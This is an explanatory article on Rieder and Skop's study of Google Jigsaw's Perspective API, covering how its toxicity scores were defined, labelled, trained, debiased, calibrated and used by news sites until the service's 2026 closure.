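# Rieder and Skop's study of Perspective API and machine moderation

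## The study, its authors and its sources

Perspective API is a web service that scores online comments for "toxicity". Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has run it since 2017, and news sites and other forums use the scores to help moderate what readers post. In *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021), an article in the journal *Big Data & Society*, the media scholars Bernhard Rieder and Yarden Skop examined how the service developed and who influenced it.

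Rieder and Skop mainly argue that setting "human" against "machine" moderation hides the many ways the two combine in a working system. Hired workers labelled the comments from which Perspective learned, and moderators at the *New York Times* supplied years of their own decisions. Engineers turned both into software, and each website's staff still choose what happens to a comment that scores high. A site that installs Perspective therefore still relies on human judgement, much of it made earlier by people outside the site.

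### From a comment to a score

Content moderation covers the rules, design choices and interventions an online community uses to keep discussion usable and prevent abuse. Much of the work is reading comments. When Perspective launched, according to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, a team at the *New York Times* was reviewing an average of 11,000 comments a day before publication, and the paper could open comments on only about 10 percent of its articles.

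Software can do part of this work in two ways, which Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020), in *Algorithmic content moderation*, call matching and classification. Matching compares a new upload with a database of known items. After the Christchurch mosque attack in 2019, for instance, Facebook added digital fingerprints of about 800 versions of the gunman's video to a shared industry database so that member companies could block further copies. A newly typed insult has no earlier copy to match, so a website needs a classifier to detect it, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort or score new items.

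A spam filter uses emails that people have marked as spam or not spam to work out how strongly each word is associated with either label. Every word in a new message contributes to its classification, so, as Rieder and Hofmann (2020) point out in *Towards platform observability*, nobody can easily trace the result back to a single cause. Perspective works on the same principle. It learned from hundreds of thousands of comments that human reviewers had labelled, and it scores a new comment by its similarity to the ones they labelled toxic.

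A website uses Perspective through a web API (application programming interface), which lets one program send a request to another over the internet and get a structured reply. The request contains the comment as plain text and the names of the attributes to score. Attributes are the qualities Perspective can score, such as TOXICITY, and Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists others, including INSULT, PROFANITY and THREAT. The reply gives a separate score from 0 to 1 for each attribute requested. According to Google's *commentanalyzer v1alpha1.comments*, a technical reference for programmers, it can include scores for separate passages as well as a summary score for the whole comment. In the week Perspective launched, a journalist tested the comment "Trolls are stupid" for MIT Technology Review's *It's Easy to Slip Toxic Language Past Alphabet's Toxic-Comment Detector*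 (2017), and it scored 96 percent, or 0.96, for toxicity. The friendly greeting in Google's tutorial *Get started with Perspective API* gets a low score.

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. A toxicity score, such as the 0.96, estimates how likely a reader is to see a comment that way, not how severe the comment is. A mild insult that nearly everyone finds rude can therefore score higher than a much more serious remark that readers would disagree about.

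Perspective only scores a comment, and each site decides what to do with the score. At the launch, Google suggested that publishers might flag comments for their moderators, show writers the likely effect of their words as they typed, or let readers sort a discussion by toxicity. Rieder and Skop call this choice "orchestration". It complicates the simple typology of Gorwa and colleagues, who class Perspective as a "hard" system, meaning one that blocks or removes content. A site can use the score to remove comments automatically, though Jigsaw's own documentation discourages fully automated moderation, or it can show the score to a moderator without removing anything.

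### Jigsaw

Jigsaw began in 2010 as Google Ideas, a self-described "think tank" in New York under Jared Cohen, who had come from the US State Department. In February 2016 Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, renamed it and gave it a wider brief. Reisinger (2016) reported in *Google's Plan To Fight 'Violent Extremism'* that the new "technology incubator" was to work on violent extremism, online censorship and digital attacks, and that Schmidt added money laundering, police brutality and human trafficking to the list. A group inside Jigsaw called Conversation AI took on comment sections, and its main product is Perspective. Jigsaw had only about 50 employees when Rieder and Skop wrote.

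For a time, the unit was an arm of Alphabet separate from Google. Bastone reports in *Google Swallows Another Alphabet Unit* that Alphabet "quietly" folded it back into Google. This is why the study uses the phrase "Google unit."

Perspective's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The closure will affect much more than comment sections, because researchers have also used the scores as measurements. Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat the service as measurement infrastructure for computational social science and for evaluating large language models.

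### The authors

Rieder is an associate professor of new media and digital culture at the University of Amsterdam. His book *Engines of Order* (2020) is a history of the techniques that software uses to rank, classify and recommend, from indexing methods that broke with library tradition to machine learning and network algorithms. In it, he argues that programmers rarely start from nothing and constantly draw on existing methods and knowledge. The study of Perspective also examines where the system's parts came from.

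Rieder's other line of work concerns how outsiders can learn about a large platform. With Jeanette Hofmann of the Berlin Social Science Center, he proposed the term "observability". They argue that a platform's decisions emerge from many programs in many places and shift as users change their behaviour, so a single inspection yields a snapshot at best. In their view, people who call for transparency wrongly assume that a platform is a black box a regulator could open. Rieder and Hofmann therefore focus on the practical conditions under which outsiders can keep observing. The idea has since had some influence in law, where *Outside the Black Box* applies it to the transparency rules of the European Union's Digital Services Act. Perspective is well suited to this kind of observation, since anyone with access to the API can send it text and study what comes back.

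Before studying machine moderation, Skop worked as a journalist in Israel for more than a decade, most recently at the newspaper *Haaretz*, where she was an investigative reporter and education correspondent and helped build the news desk's digital strategy. According to the University of Siegen's profile *Skop, Yarden, M.A.*, her doctoral research is on the relations between news publishers and large platform companies, with automated moderation and fact-checking as case studies. She also advises non-governmental organisations on online harassment.

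Skop later developed the theme in *How Fact-Checkers Are Becoming Machine Learners* (Skop and Schjøtt Hansen, 2024), which combined interviews with 18 fact-checkers from eight countries with four months of fieldwork at a Danish fact-checking organisation. The study examined the programme in which Meta, the owner of Facebook, pays such organisations to label claims on its platforms. Some fact-checkers helped train Meta's software by deliberately labelling posts as true or marking the system's false alarms to improve it. Moderators at the *New York Times* had also helped train Perspective, but they had tagged comments for their own purposes long before anyone thought of training software on the tags.

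### Two questions and a refusal

Rieder and Skop ask how Perspective combines technologies, data, labour and values into a system whose decisions have real consequences. They also ask which organisational logics shape it, both as a project and as a part of Google.

Rieder and Skop use the word "fabrics" for the subject of their first question. They prefer it to a neutral term such as "components" because somebody has woven the parts together on purpose and a fabric is hard to take apart. A newspaper that builds its comment section around Perspective, for example, may find itself tied to Google. The second question follows from this risk, because Rieder and Skop saw a tension between a cooperative arrangement, in which partners, researchers and users shared in building and criticising the system, and the tendency of other organisations to become dependent on a large platform company.

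Rieder and Skop declined to run another test for bias, partly because journalists and computer scientists had already done so. Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017), for example, reported a toxicity score of 87 percent for the sentence "I am a gay black woman". Their main reason came from *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's critique of transparency as an ideal. That ideal rests on the assumptions that disclosure makes a system visible, that seeing it amounts to understanding it, and that understanding it makes control possible. Ananny and Crawford argue that this reasoning fails for algorithmic systems because there is no single thing to look into. Such a system depends on the surroundings in which people use it, and holding it to account means understanding how the whole works.

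The argument is persuasive up to a point when applied to Perspective. Suppose a harmless comment scores 0.9. One site hides it permanently, another warns the writer, who posts it anyway, and a third sends it to a moderator, who lets it through. A bias test of the classifier gives the same result in all three cases, although the harm differs greatly. The test also cannot reveal who chose the labels or who could change them.

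Ananny and Crawford's argument is a good reason to study more than the classifier, but someone still has to measure how large the classifier's errors are and whom they affect, because those errors reach every site that uses its scores. Rieder and Skop do not suggest otherwise. They describe their work as focused "less" on whether the models are biased and more on the processes and relationships behind them.

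### Evidence and method

Most of the evidence is published material, and most of that came from Jigsaw. Rieder and Skop read its websites, developer blog, academic papers and documentation for programmers. They also went through its repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, which included the instructions for hired workers on how to label comments. They used a Google machine learning course that takes Perspective as its example, and the records of three contests that Jigsaw held on Kaggle, a Google-owned site where teams compete to build the best model for a task. Press reports filled in some of the history, especially a long 2016 article in *Wired* on the beginnings of Conversation AI.

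Rieder and Skop also conducted interviews, the most important with Lucas Dixon, the founder of Conversation AI and by then Jigsaw's former chief scientist. They spoke to people from the *New York Times*, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and the Coral Project, which makes commenting software for news sites. They name Bassey Etim, once a community editor at the *Times*, and Andrew Losowsky, the head of Coral. They write of "several people" but don't give a number.

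Rieder and Skop call their approach close to "technography", a term from the media scholar Taina Bucher's book *If... Then* (2018). They had no access to Google's decision-making, so they could not watch the engineers work as an ethnographer would. Technography suits that situation because the researcher describes how a technology works from whatever traces are visible, and asks how people and software act on one another through it. Bucher wants to understand the "mechanisms and operational logic" of software and the purposes it serves, rather than uncover a secret formula.

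One example of how Rieder and Skop read the documentation is their treatment of an instruction named "doNotStore", which a website can add to its request so that Perspective deletes the comment after scoring it. Programmers would see this as a privacy setting, but Rieder and Skop also treat it as evidence that Jigsaw by default keeps the comments it receives, which is one way the users of a free service may supply the material used to improve it.

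Evidence of this kind is useful for showing how the parts of Perspective connect and, often, who decided what. Labelling instructions are hard to dispute because they contain the wording the workers saw. Interviews can explain why a partner shared its data or used a score for one purpose and not another. Because the sources are of several kinds, Rieder and Skop could sometimes compare a public statement with the code or a partner's account.

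Rieder and Skop could not follow decisions inside Google. They say they could "only speculate" about how Jigsaw handled matters such as speed and computing cost, and that they knew little about how it put new versions together. Jigsaw never made fully clear what was in the training data for its main models. Conversation AI acknowledged on its project page that the models were trained on more comments than the group had made available. Rieder and Skop found no information on data or partners for languages other than English, French and Spanish.

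Rieder and Skop made no measurements of their own, so the study has no new error rates and no evidence from commenters on whether warnings made them gentler or drove them away. The interviewees they list had helped to build Perspective or worked for organisations that cooperated with it. None had labelled comments for a few cents each, edited a small site with no bargaining power, or tried the service and dropped it. A partner's statement that the scores improved discussion is only an informed opinion.

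Rieder and Skop could study Perspective because Jigsaw had been unusually open, and that openness is also one of their main findings. They expect social media companies to run similar mixtures of human and machine work out of public view. That is plausible, but a system that outsiders can't examine may well differ from Perspective in exactly the ways that made Perspective possible to study. Their description has also become dated, since Perspective covered eight languages when they wrote and Jigsaw later listed 18.

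Rieder and Skop arranged their findings as five steps that lead from a general idea to a system in daily use: the definition of the problem, with its mandate and values; the models and their "ground truth", meaning the human-labelled examples that a classifier learns to reproduce; the algorithmic techniques; implementation and evolution; and orchestration. The steps emerged from the material, and Rieder and Skop offer them as a rudimentary method for examining similar systems, though they warn that the borders between the steps are porous.

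## How the toxicity score was made: documents and code

The first four of Rieder and Skop's five steps cover what happened before a website received a score.

### From harassment to "toxic language"

The project grew out of a meeting between Conversation AI and women targeted by Gamergate, a campaign of online harassment that began in 2014 and was aimed largely at women who made or wrote about video games. The group concluded that abuse makes people stop expressing themselves or leave conversations. Jigsaw then extended this conclusion to the whole internet, citing, as Rieder and Skop recount, a Pew Research Center finding that 27 percent of American internet users had chosen not to post something after seeing someone harassed. Jigsaw wrote that skilled human moderators could help, but that they often had to read every comment, which was hard to do at scale. Software that imitated them therefore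 seemed the obvious solution. The computer game League of Legends offered an encouraging precedent, as 92 percent of players reportedly changed their behaviour after automated warnings about sexist or abusive remarks.

The problem narrowed as it was turned into a product. The Pew figure concerned harassment, which can include campaigns of many people and many messages, some of them harmless when read alone. Perspective scores one comment at a time, with no record of who sent it or how many others came before, so it can pick out a crude insult but not a campaign.

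Some evidence also goes against the idea that toxic comments drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, and a study of Twitter in which toxic conversations had larger and deeper reply trees. Neither result refutes the Pew figure, since an argument can keep some readers engaged while others stop commenting. But the results make it hard to treat "likely to make someone leave" as a property of a text that is the same for every reader.

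Conversation AI listed five values for its work: community, transparency, inclusivity, privacy and "topic neutrality". Topic neutrality means that a comment should not score high merely because of its subject, since people can discuss controversial subjects in good faith. This is difficult for a classifier because the names of frequently abused groups appear often in abusive comments.

Google's business depends on the open web, so it had its own interest in this work. Lucas Dixon told Rieder and Skop that "a healthy internet is a good internet for Google", because people might otherwise move to "closed walled gardens".

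### Two sets of labels

Jigsaw had two sources of ground truth and trained separate models on each. For TOXICITY, the main attribute, it hired workers through Crowdflower, a website that distributed small paid tasks. The workers rated comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the surrounding conversation. Some of the comments came from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Each worker first had to pass a test on comments with known answers, and the instructions gave eight examples. At least ten workers rated each comment, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into a single label. The workers also answered five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the comment was threatening or insulting, and Jigsaw built further attributes from the answers.

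This procedure came from an earlier project with the Wikimedia Foundation. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) asked Crowdflower workers about personal attacks rather than toxicity. They tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. Agreement in the full data was still only 0.45, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Comparable studies had about the same level.

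Even well-trained annotators still disagree about what is toxic. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, gave Jigsaw's public definition to five annotators who had each spent at least eight weeks on training and similar work. All five read the same 1,000 tweets, and the number each called toxic ranged from 12 to 103.

Merging the ratings hides such differences. If seven out of ten workers call a comment an attack, a majority vote records it as an attack, just as if all ten had agreed. Wulczyn and colleagues also trained models on the share of workers who called a comment an attack, 0.7 in this case, and these models predicted even the majority's verdict better than models trained on majority votes. Jigsaw later acknowledged in *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, its text for a Kaggle contest, that majority voting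 "discards meaningful information".

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make someone leave a discussion. The workers' instructions described a comment that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "*or* otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion" (emphasis added). Hartmann and colleagues point out that the public definition requires both conditions, while workers needed only one to call a comment toxic.

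The comment "That's a damn silly idea, but go on" is a little rude but would probably drive nobody away, so it is not toxic under the public definition. A worker who followed the instructions could mark it toxic for rudeness alone. The instructions also changed "likely" to "somewhat likely" and added giving up on sharing one's perspective as an alternative to leaving. All of these changes widen the category, so a site that relied on the public definition was using a model trained to find something broader. The wording alone can't show how many labels the changes affected, and workers may not have read it so closely.

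The other source of labels was the *New York Times*, which shared 16 million moderated comments going back to 2007. Jigsaw released eight models trained on them. Some, such as ATTACK_ON_AUTHOR and INFLAMMATORY, detect aggression, while INCOHERENT and UNSUBSTANTIAL detect comments that are poor but not aggressive. LIKELY_TO_REJECT covers every reason the newspaper's moderators had for rejecting a comment.

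These labels record decisions made at work by people who knew the newspaper's readers and standards, so they are more realistic than survey answers but less tidy. Bassey Etim, the former community editor, told Rieder and Skop that his team would have used finer tags had it known what they would be for. Most rejected comments were tagged "inflammatory". He added that the data "worked well enough". Other news outlets went on to encourage high-quality discussion with LIKELY_TO_REJECT, which estimates whether a *Times* moderator would have rejected a comment.

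### From words to numbers

Before a computer can learn from these labels, the comments must be turned into numbers. In the early work with Wikipedia, Conversation AI used a "bag of words", which in its simplest form counts the words in a comment and ignores their order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" therefore produce the same counts. Wulczyn and colleagues found that counting short runs of letters worked better than counting whole words, probably because a misspelled swear word still shares most of its letter runs with the correct spelling.

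The production models that Rieder and Skop examined used GloVe, short for Global Vectors, a method that turns each word into a long list of numbers called a vector. GloVe derives the numbers from how often words occur near one another in a large body of text. "Idiot" and "moron" tend to appear near the same words, so their vectors are similar, and a model trained on labelled comments containing one can apply some of what it learned to the other.

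Jigsaw fed the vectors into a neural network, a chain of simple calculations with adjustable weights. During training, the software repeatedly compared the network's output for each comment with the human label and changed the weights slightly to reduce the difference. In the finished model, certain words and combinations of words raise or lower the score. Rieder and Skop describe this as a statistical form of "if-then".

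The network used only the text of a comment. It could in principle have used the preceding comments, readers' votes or the writer's history. The API had a field for context, but Perspective ignored it. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists a study in which seeing the previous comment changed a significant share of human labels, though adding context did not improve the classifiers. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the system also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from the documentation. Abuse at the end of a long comment might therefore have escaped notice.

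Jigsaw also got ideas from outside through its contests on Kaggle. The first contest used about 160,000 labelled Wikipedia comments and drew about 4,500 teams. The winners combined several kinds of word vector, and translated comments into other languages and back to create extra training examples. Rieder and Skop call the contests an important and cheap source of input for a unit with so few employees.

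But Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, considered many of the techniques in the top entries impractical for a live service. They estimated that the winner of the third contest, on multilingual comments, had combined models with more than 5 billion adjustable weights in total. Their own model came close to the winner's accuracy with 268 million. Jigsaw therefore gained mostly ideas and publicly tested data from the contests.

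The model that Lees and colleagues describe reads bytes, the small units in which computers store text, instead of using word vectors. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, and a Chinese character usually takes three. The model considers blocks of one to four bytes at each position, learns which blocks are useful, and passes the result to a transformer, a kind of neural network that relates each part of a text to the others. Because it has no fixed list of words, it can better handle emojis, mixed languages and spellings such as "1d10t". In a test that replaced letters with look-alike symbols, it beat every rival once any letters were replaced, although all the models got worse as more were replaced.

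In pretraining, the model learned to fill in hidden stretches of text, which requires no labels. Half of the pretraining text came from a public collection of web pages and half from a private corpus of about 4.6 billion messages and comments. The model then learned to recognise toxicity from 38 million labelled records, most of them English.

Jigsaw launched the model for ten new languages in December 2021, two months after Rieder and Skop's article appeared. English and the other languages already on offer stayed on their existing models, and Lees and colleagues planned to move them later. The new model was only slightly better for English. On Jigsaw's own test data, it had a 97.7 percent chance of ranking a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, compared with 97.4 percent for the old English model.

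Rieder and Skop suspected that users of the free service "pay" with their data, and Lees and colleagues confirmed it. The private corpus included comments that websites had sent to Perspective for scoring, and the labelled records also came from live traffic. Both excluded requests in which the website had set the "doNotStore" flag. The website made that choice, not the person who wrote the comment. It is unknown how much of the 4.6 billion came from API traffic and how much from partners who shared it deliberately.

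### Updates and the repair of identity-term bias

Jigsaw released Perspective's models in numbered versions, and the models did not learn continuously from the text they scored. The latest version that Rieder and Skop could find, TOXICITY@6, dated from August 2018. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw also retrained models without announcing it.

Besides the stored comments, Jigsaw had two other sources of material for updates. Anyone could offer a dataset through an online form, but Jigsaw wanted more than 100,000 labelled comments or more than a million unlabelled ones, which ruled out most small sites. Any site could use a function called "SuggestCommentScore" to submit the score a comment should have received, so moderators who corrected mistakes this way also helped maintain Google's model.

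The most important revision dealt with identity terms. Jigsaw answered criticism of the score for "I am a gay black woman" by calling Perspective an early technology that "will naturally improve over time", as Roberts (2017) reported in *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*. Jigsaw's own research shows that improvement took deliberate work. In slides presented at Data Council, a conference for data engineers, Jigsaw reported that a model trained without any correction gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82.

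In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 percent of all comments. Since about a tenth of the comments were toxic, these rounded figures imply that more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The model learned this pattern and applied it to sentences where it didn't hold.

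The team began the repair by listing 51 identity terms by hand. For the terms with the worst imbalance, it added harmless passages from Wikipedia articles until the proportion of toxic examples matched that of the whole dataset. It did this separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be short. In total, it added 4,620 passages. The team did not need to label them all, because encyclopedia articles are rarely abusive, and a check of 1,000 passages found 99.5 percent non-toxic.

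To measure the effect, the team put each term into template sentences, some harmless ("I am a ... person, ask me anything") and some abusive ("I hate all ..."). This produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. The team then compared how often the model wrongly flagged harmless sentences containing each term. Differences between terms fell by 29 percent after the repair, while accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. A control model trained with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages showed no improvement, so the gain came from the choice of passages, not the extra data.

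The experiment is careful, but the team looked for imbalances only in the 51 listed terms and tested only sentences containing them. If abusive comments in the training data often contained "working-class", the model could learn to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. Nobody would add harmless passages to correct this, and the templates would not reveal it. Some benefit might carry over from similar words, but the test could not show that. Rieder and Skop found terms for ethnicity, sexual orientation, age and disability in Jigsaw's list, but none for class. Dixon and colleagues acknowledged that their method depended on a list and hoped to remove this dependence in later work.

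Template sentences are also much simpler than real comments. Jigsaw addressed this in its second Kaggle contest, which used about two million comments from the defunct commenting platform Civil Comments. Raters had marked references to identities in part of the collection, so teams could measure bias on real comments.

The problem returned with new languages. Lees and colleagues tested their model with templates in 12 languages. At least half the time, it rated harmless sentences containing Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual" as more toxic than toxic sentences about other groups. Lees and colleagues concluded that the model needed further work explicitly aimed at bias.

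### Reading a score of 0.7

Jigsaw described its score, a number between 0 and 1, as a probability. The probability that a comment is toxic depends on how common toxic comments are. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised its scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than on most websites.

A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that 0.7 were a true probability on the half-toxic dataset, so that 70 of every 100 comments with that score were toxic. The odds are then 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. Toxic and harmless comments were equally common to begin with, so the whole of this factor comes from the text of the comment. Now take a website where only 5 percent of comments are toxic. The odds before reading a comment are 0.05 to 0.95, or 0.0526. The same evidence multiplies them by 2.33:

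2.33 × 0.0526 = 0.123

Odds of 0.123 correspond to a probability of 0.123 / 1.123, or about 11 percent. A moderator who removed every comment with this score would be wrong roughly eight times out of nine. In Wulczyn and colleagues' random sample from Wikipedia, 0.9 percent of comments were personal attacks. If toxic comments were equally rare, the probability would be about 2 percent.

These figures are an illustration. Real Perspective scores are not calibrated in this way, and converting one into a probability for a particular site requires labelling some of that site's comments. Vidgen and colleagues did this for tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election, and found that a score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of roughly 0.2 that most of their annotators would call the tweet toxic. Perspective still ranked the tweets well, usually scoring toxic ones above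 harmless ones. A site could therefore rely on the scores more for deciding what a moderator should read first than as literal probabilities.

Jigsaw did not publish its normalisation method in full. As Vidgen and colleagues understood it, the method's main purpose was to let sites keep the same threshold, such as 0.8, when Jigsaw updated the model.

### What stayed unpublished

Jigsaw released individual ratings by almost 9,000 people for the second contest, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. Outsiders can use these ratings to see how often raters disagreed, but not to check the production models, whose full training data stayed private. When Rieder and Skop looked, Jigsaw had published a model card, a standard summary of a model's purpose and performance, only for the English version of TOXICITY.

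Some of the French and Spanish training data came from partners such as the newspapers *Le Monde* and *El País*. Rieder and Skop found nothing comparable for other languages. Lees and colleagues later disclosed that Jigsaw had translated comments from its live traffic into several languages to make training data, but they did not say how much for each language. It is therefore unclear how far a score in Polish or Korean reflects insults that speakers of those languages actually use.

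Outsiders know least about the people who did the labelling. Hartmann and colleagues found no record of the annotators' demographics. They also call the annotation process undocumented, which is slightly overstated because the workers' instructions were on GitHub. If Perspective scores one dialect higher than another, an outsider can measure the gap but can't tell whether it comes from who the annotators were, the instructions they followed or the comments they saw.

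## Who controlled the system: interviews, deployments and the closure

In orchestration, the last of Rieder and Skop's five steps, each site had to choose whether to respond to a high score by warning the writer, tagging the comment for a moderator or hiding it, and whether people could appeal if their comments were hidden.

### What sites did with the score

By default, Coral Talk, an open-source commenting system for news sites, warned the writer when a comment scored above 0.8, according to The Coral Project's guide *Toxic Comments*. The writer could change the comment or submit it anyway. A revised comment that scored below the threshold appeared as normal, while one that still scored above it went to a moderator for a final decision. Writers got one warning per comment. The Coral Project's *Toxic Avenging* (2017) explains that this limit was meant to make the system harder to game. With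 unlimited attempts, a writer could keep altering an insult until it passed.

Andrew Losowsky, the head of Coral, told Rieder and Skop that his team had chosen "AI assisted human moderation rather than AI Moderation" from the beginning. He also saw the warning as a way to be open with commenters about the use of AI. Coral had practical reasons for caution too, since in 2017 it knew that Perspective produced troubling false positives and considered the system a long way from ready to moderate without people. Coral later served nearly 50 publishers, including the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*, in 12 countries.

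Some evidence suggests that warnings changed what people wrote. In a press release, Jigsaw (2021) reported a controlled study with the American newspaper company McClatchy in which 40 percent of users changed their comment after a warning from Coral. At OpenWeb, another commenting platform, 44.7 percent of the commenters who edited their language replaced or removed offensive words, and 7.6 percent rewrote the whole comment. The OpenWeb percentages exclude everyone who ignored the warning, and Jigsaw did not say what the remaining editors changed, so some may only have disguised a swear word.

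The Spanish newspaper *El País* also warned commenters as they tried to post. Its experienced moderators handled the comments with higher toxicity scores, and newer moderators handled the rest. Delgado (2019), in *How El País used AI to make their comments section less toxic*, reported that average toxicity had fallen by 7 percent and the number of comments had risen by 19 percent. Delgado, a product director at the newspaper's publisher, was writing on Google's blog and had no comparison group. If the newspaper measured toxicity with Perspective, commenters could also have lowered the average without becoming kinder, by avoiding words that Perspective penalised.

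Disqus, which supplies comment sections to many websites, used the score only to attach a "toxic" tag that moderators could see and sort by. It did not hide comments automatically or show moderators the score itself, and they could not remove a mistaken tag. According to Disqus' help page *Toxic Mod Filter*, a toxic comment had at least two of four properties, among them trolling and a lack of contribution. That test appears in neither Jigsaw's public definition nor its instructions to the workers who labelled the training data, so a moderator who trusted the help page would have misunderstood what the tag meant.

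Twitter built Perspective into a tool for outside developers, who could use the tool in software that hid replies, for example for a company monitoring its brand. Someone whose reply was hidden might have had to trace the decision through the company, the software developer and Twitter before reaching Google's score. Rieder and Skop use the case to show how one API can be built into another.

Jigsaw's own browser extension, Tune, let readers turn a dial to set how much toxicity they saw on sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit. The sites did not have to cooperate or remove anything. This avoids arguments about censorship, but a threat hidden from its target remains visible to everyone else. Rieder and Skop say this matters in cases of social unrest and radicalisation.

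### Moderator at the *New York Times*

Jigsaw developed its other tool, Moderator, with the *New York Times*. Each comment appeared as a dot on a chart, positioned by how likely it was to be rejected. Moderators read samples from different parts of the chart and could then act on whole groups of comments. One of Rieder and Skop's interviewees said that grouping the low-scoring comments "really lightens up the mental load", because moderators no longer had to expect something awful at any second.

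The *Times* had 14 moderators when it introduced Moderator in June 2017. It planned to open comments on about 25 percent of articles, up from 10 percent. It hoped to reach 80 percent by the end of the year, CNN (2017) reported. Moderator was already approving around 20 percent of comments, according to Digital Trends' *Alphabet is helping The New York Times improve its comments section*.

*Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* (Rajadesingan, 2026) later compared 79,824 *Times* articles from matching months before and after the change. The estimated share with comment sections rose from 12 to 27 percent for articles on contentious social issues such as abortion, and from 9 to 25 percent for all others. Both shares remained far below 80 percent. The biggest gains were in sections such as Crosswords & Games, Real Estate and Movies, many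 of which had rarely allowed comments before. The newspaper still decided which subjects its readers could discuss, and it used much of its new capacity on the less political ones.

The quality of published comments on social issues barely changed. None of Rajadesingan's nine measures moved by more than 1.2 percentage points. The measures came from Perspective's models, which human coders had checked on a sample. The study had no data on rejected comments and can't separate the effect of the software from anything else that changed at the *Times* in those years. Still, the result counts against the fear that faster moderation would let in much worse comments.

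### The uses Jigsaw advised against

Jigsaw's documentation advised against fully automated moderation, because "machine learning models will always make some mistakes". For privacy reasons, it also advised against "character judgment", in which a site makes scores part of a user's profile.

Some partners came close to fully automating moderation and to publicly rating users. FACEIT, a European gaming platform, used toxicity scores to warn or ban players, and a human moderator got involved only if a player appealed. Jigsaw advertised this use in its 2021 press release and credited it with a 20 percent reduction in toxic messages. *El País* stored scores for analysis and could check whether "some commenters always have high toxicity", as Delgado put it. This was not a public rating, but it used scores for individual comments to judge a person.

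Delgado also wrote that *El País* aimed to improve the conversation by "not running certain articles" that it knew would not attract positive comments. Taken literally, the plan would let readers' expected behaviour, as measured by Google's software, influence what the newspaper published. He may have meant only that it would close comments on those articles.

### The case for the multi-polar model

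Of the two organisational logics that Rieder and Skop found in Perspective, the more hopeful is the cooperative one, which they call "multi-polar".

The range of deployments is good evidence that Jigsaw separated the score from its use. Coral could give writers a second chance while Disqus left them alone, and a gaming forum that allowed swearing could ignore PROFANITY scores and act only on THREAT scores. A social media company, by contrast, usually builds its classifier, rules and interface together and keeps all of them private.

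Outsiders could also influence the models by publishing criticism, sending corrections or sharing comments for training. Rieder and Skop thought the same channels could let marginalised groups help choose identity terms or contest scores, although Jigsaw would have had to do much more to make that happen.

Partners had much less say over what counted as toxic. In the Community Signal podcast interview *Machine Learning by Communities, for Communities*, Perspective's product manager Cj Adams gave the example of sports fans who enjoy talking about "crushing and killing" the other team. A general model might mistake this for a threat. Sites could adjust thresholds and combine attributes, but a community could not yet upload examples of what it considered toxic and get back its own model, which Adams described as a "long term dream".

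### The case for platformization

The other logic, known as platformization, is growing dependence on a large platform company. Google supplied the money and data centres that made Perspective possible, and its reputation helped attract partners. Google could also change the terms. The service was free, but Jigsaw warned in its documentation that it might one day charge for heavier use.

The partners were far from equal. The *Times* had a huge archive of moderated comments, which gave Google a reason to build tools with the newspaper. Bassey Etim, the newspaper's former community editor, told Rieder and Skop that his team was "really happy with" the resulting model. A small local paper had no such archive and had to use the models as they were, often through a company like Disqus that had already decided how to use them.

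Rieder and Skop connect this to what the media scholar Efrat Nechushtai calls infrastructural capture, in which a watchdog can't operate sustainably without services from the businesses it is supposed to scrutinise. News publishers already relied on Google for readers, advertising income and audience statistics, and some received support from its journalism programmes. The *El País* partnership, for example, began when the Google News Initiative contacted the paper. A publisher that also depends on Google to keep its comment section open has one more reason to avoid conflict with the company.

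Perspective alone would be weak evidence of capture. A newspaper that loses its readers from Google Search may go out of business, but one that loses its toxicity scores can hire moderators or close its comments, as several did before Perspective existed. The argument is stronger for Google's services as a whole, and Rieder and Skop present Perspective as one more of them. They offer no case of a publisher softening its coverage of Google.

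Rieder and Skop were also unsure how long the cooperative side of Perspective would last. Public communication about the project had declined after a promising start, and they wondered whether openness had served its purpose. Google's dismissal of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in late 2020 gave them another reason for pessimism.

### What happened when Google stopped

Rieder and Skop asked in their conclusion, "What if Google decides to stop the project altogether?" Under the closure terms, Jigsaw handled requests for access and larger quotas only until February 2026, though the service runs to the end of that year. Jigsaw refused to offer direct migration support and referred users to "various tools" inspired by Perspective, without naming any.

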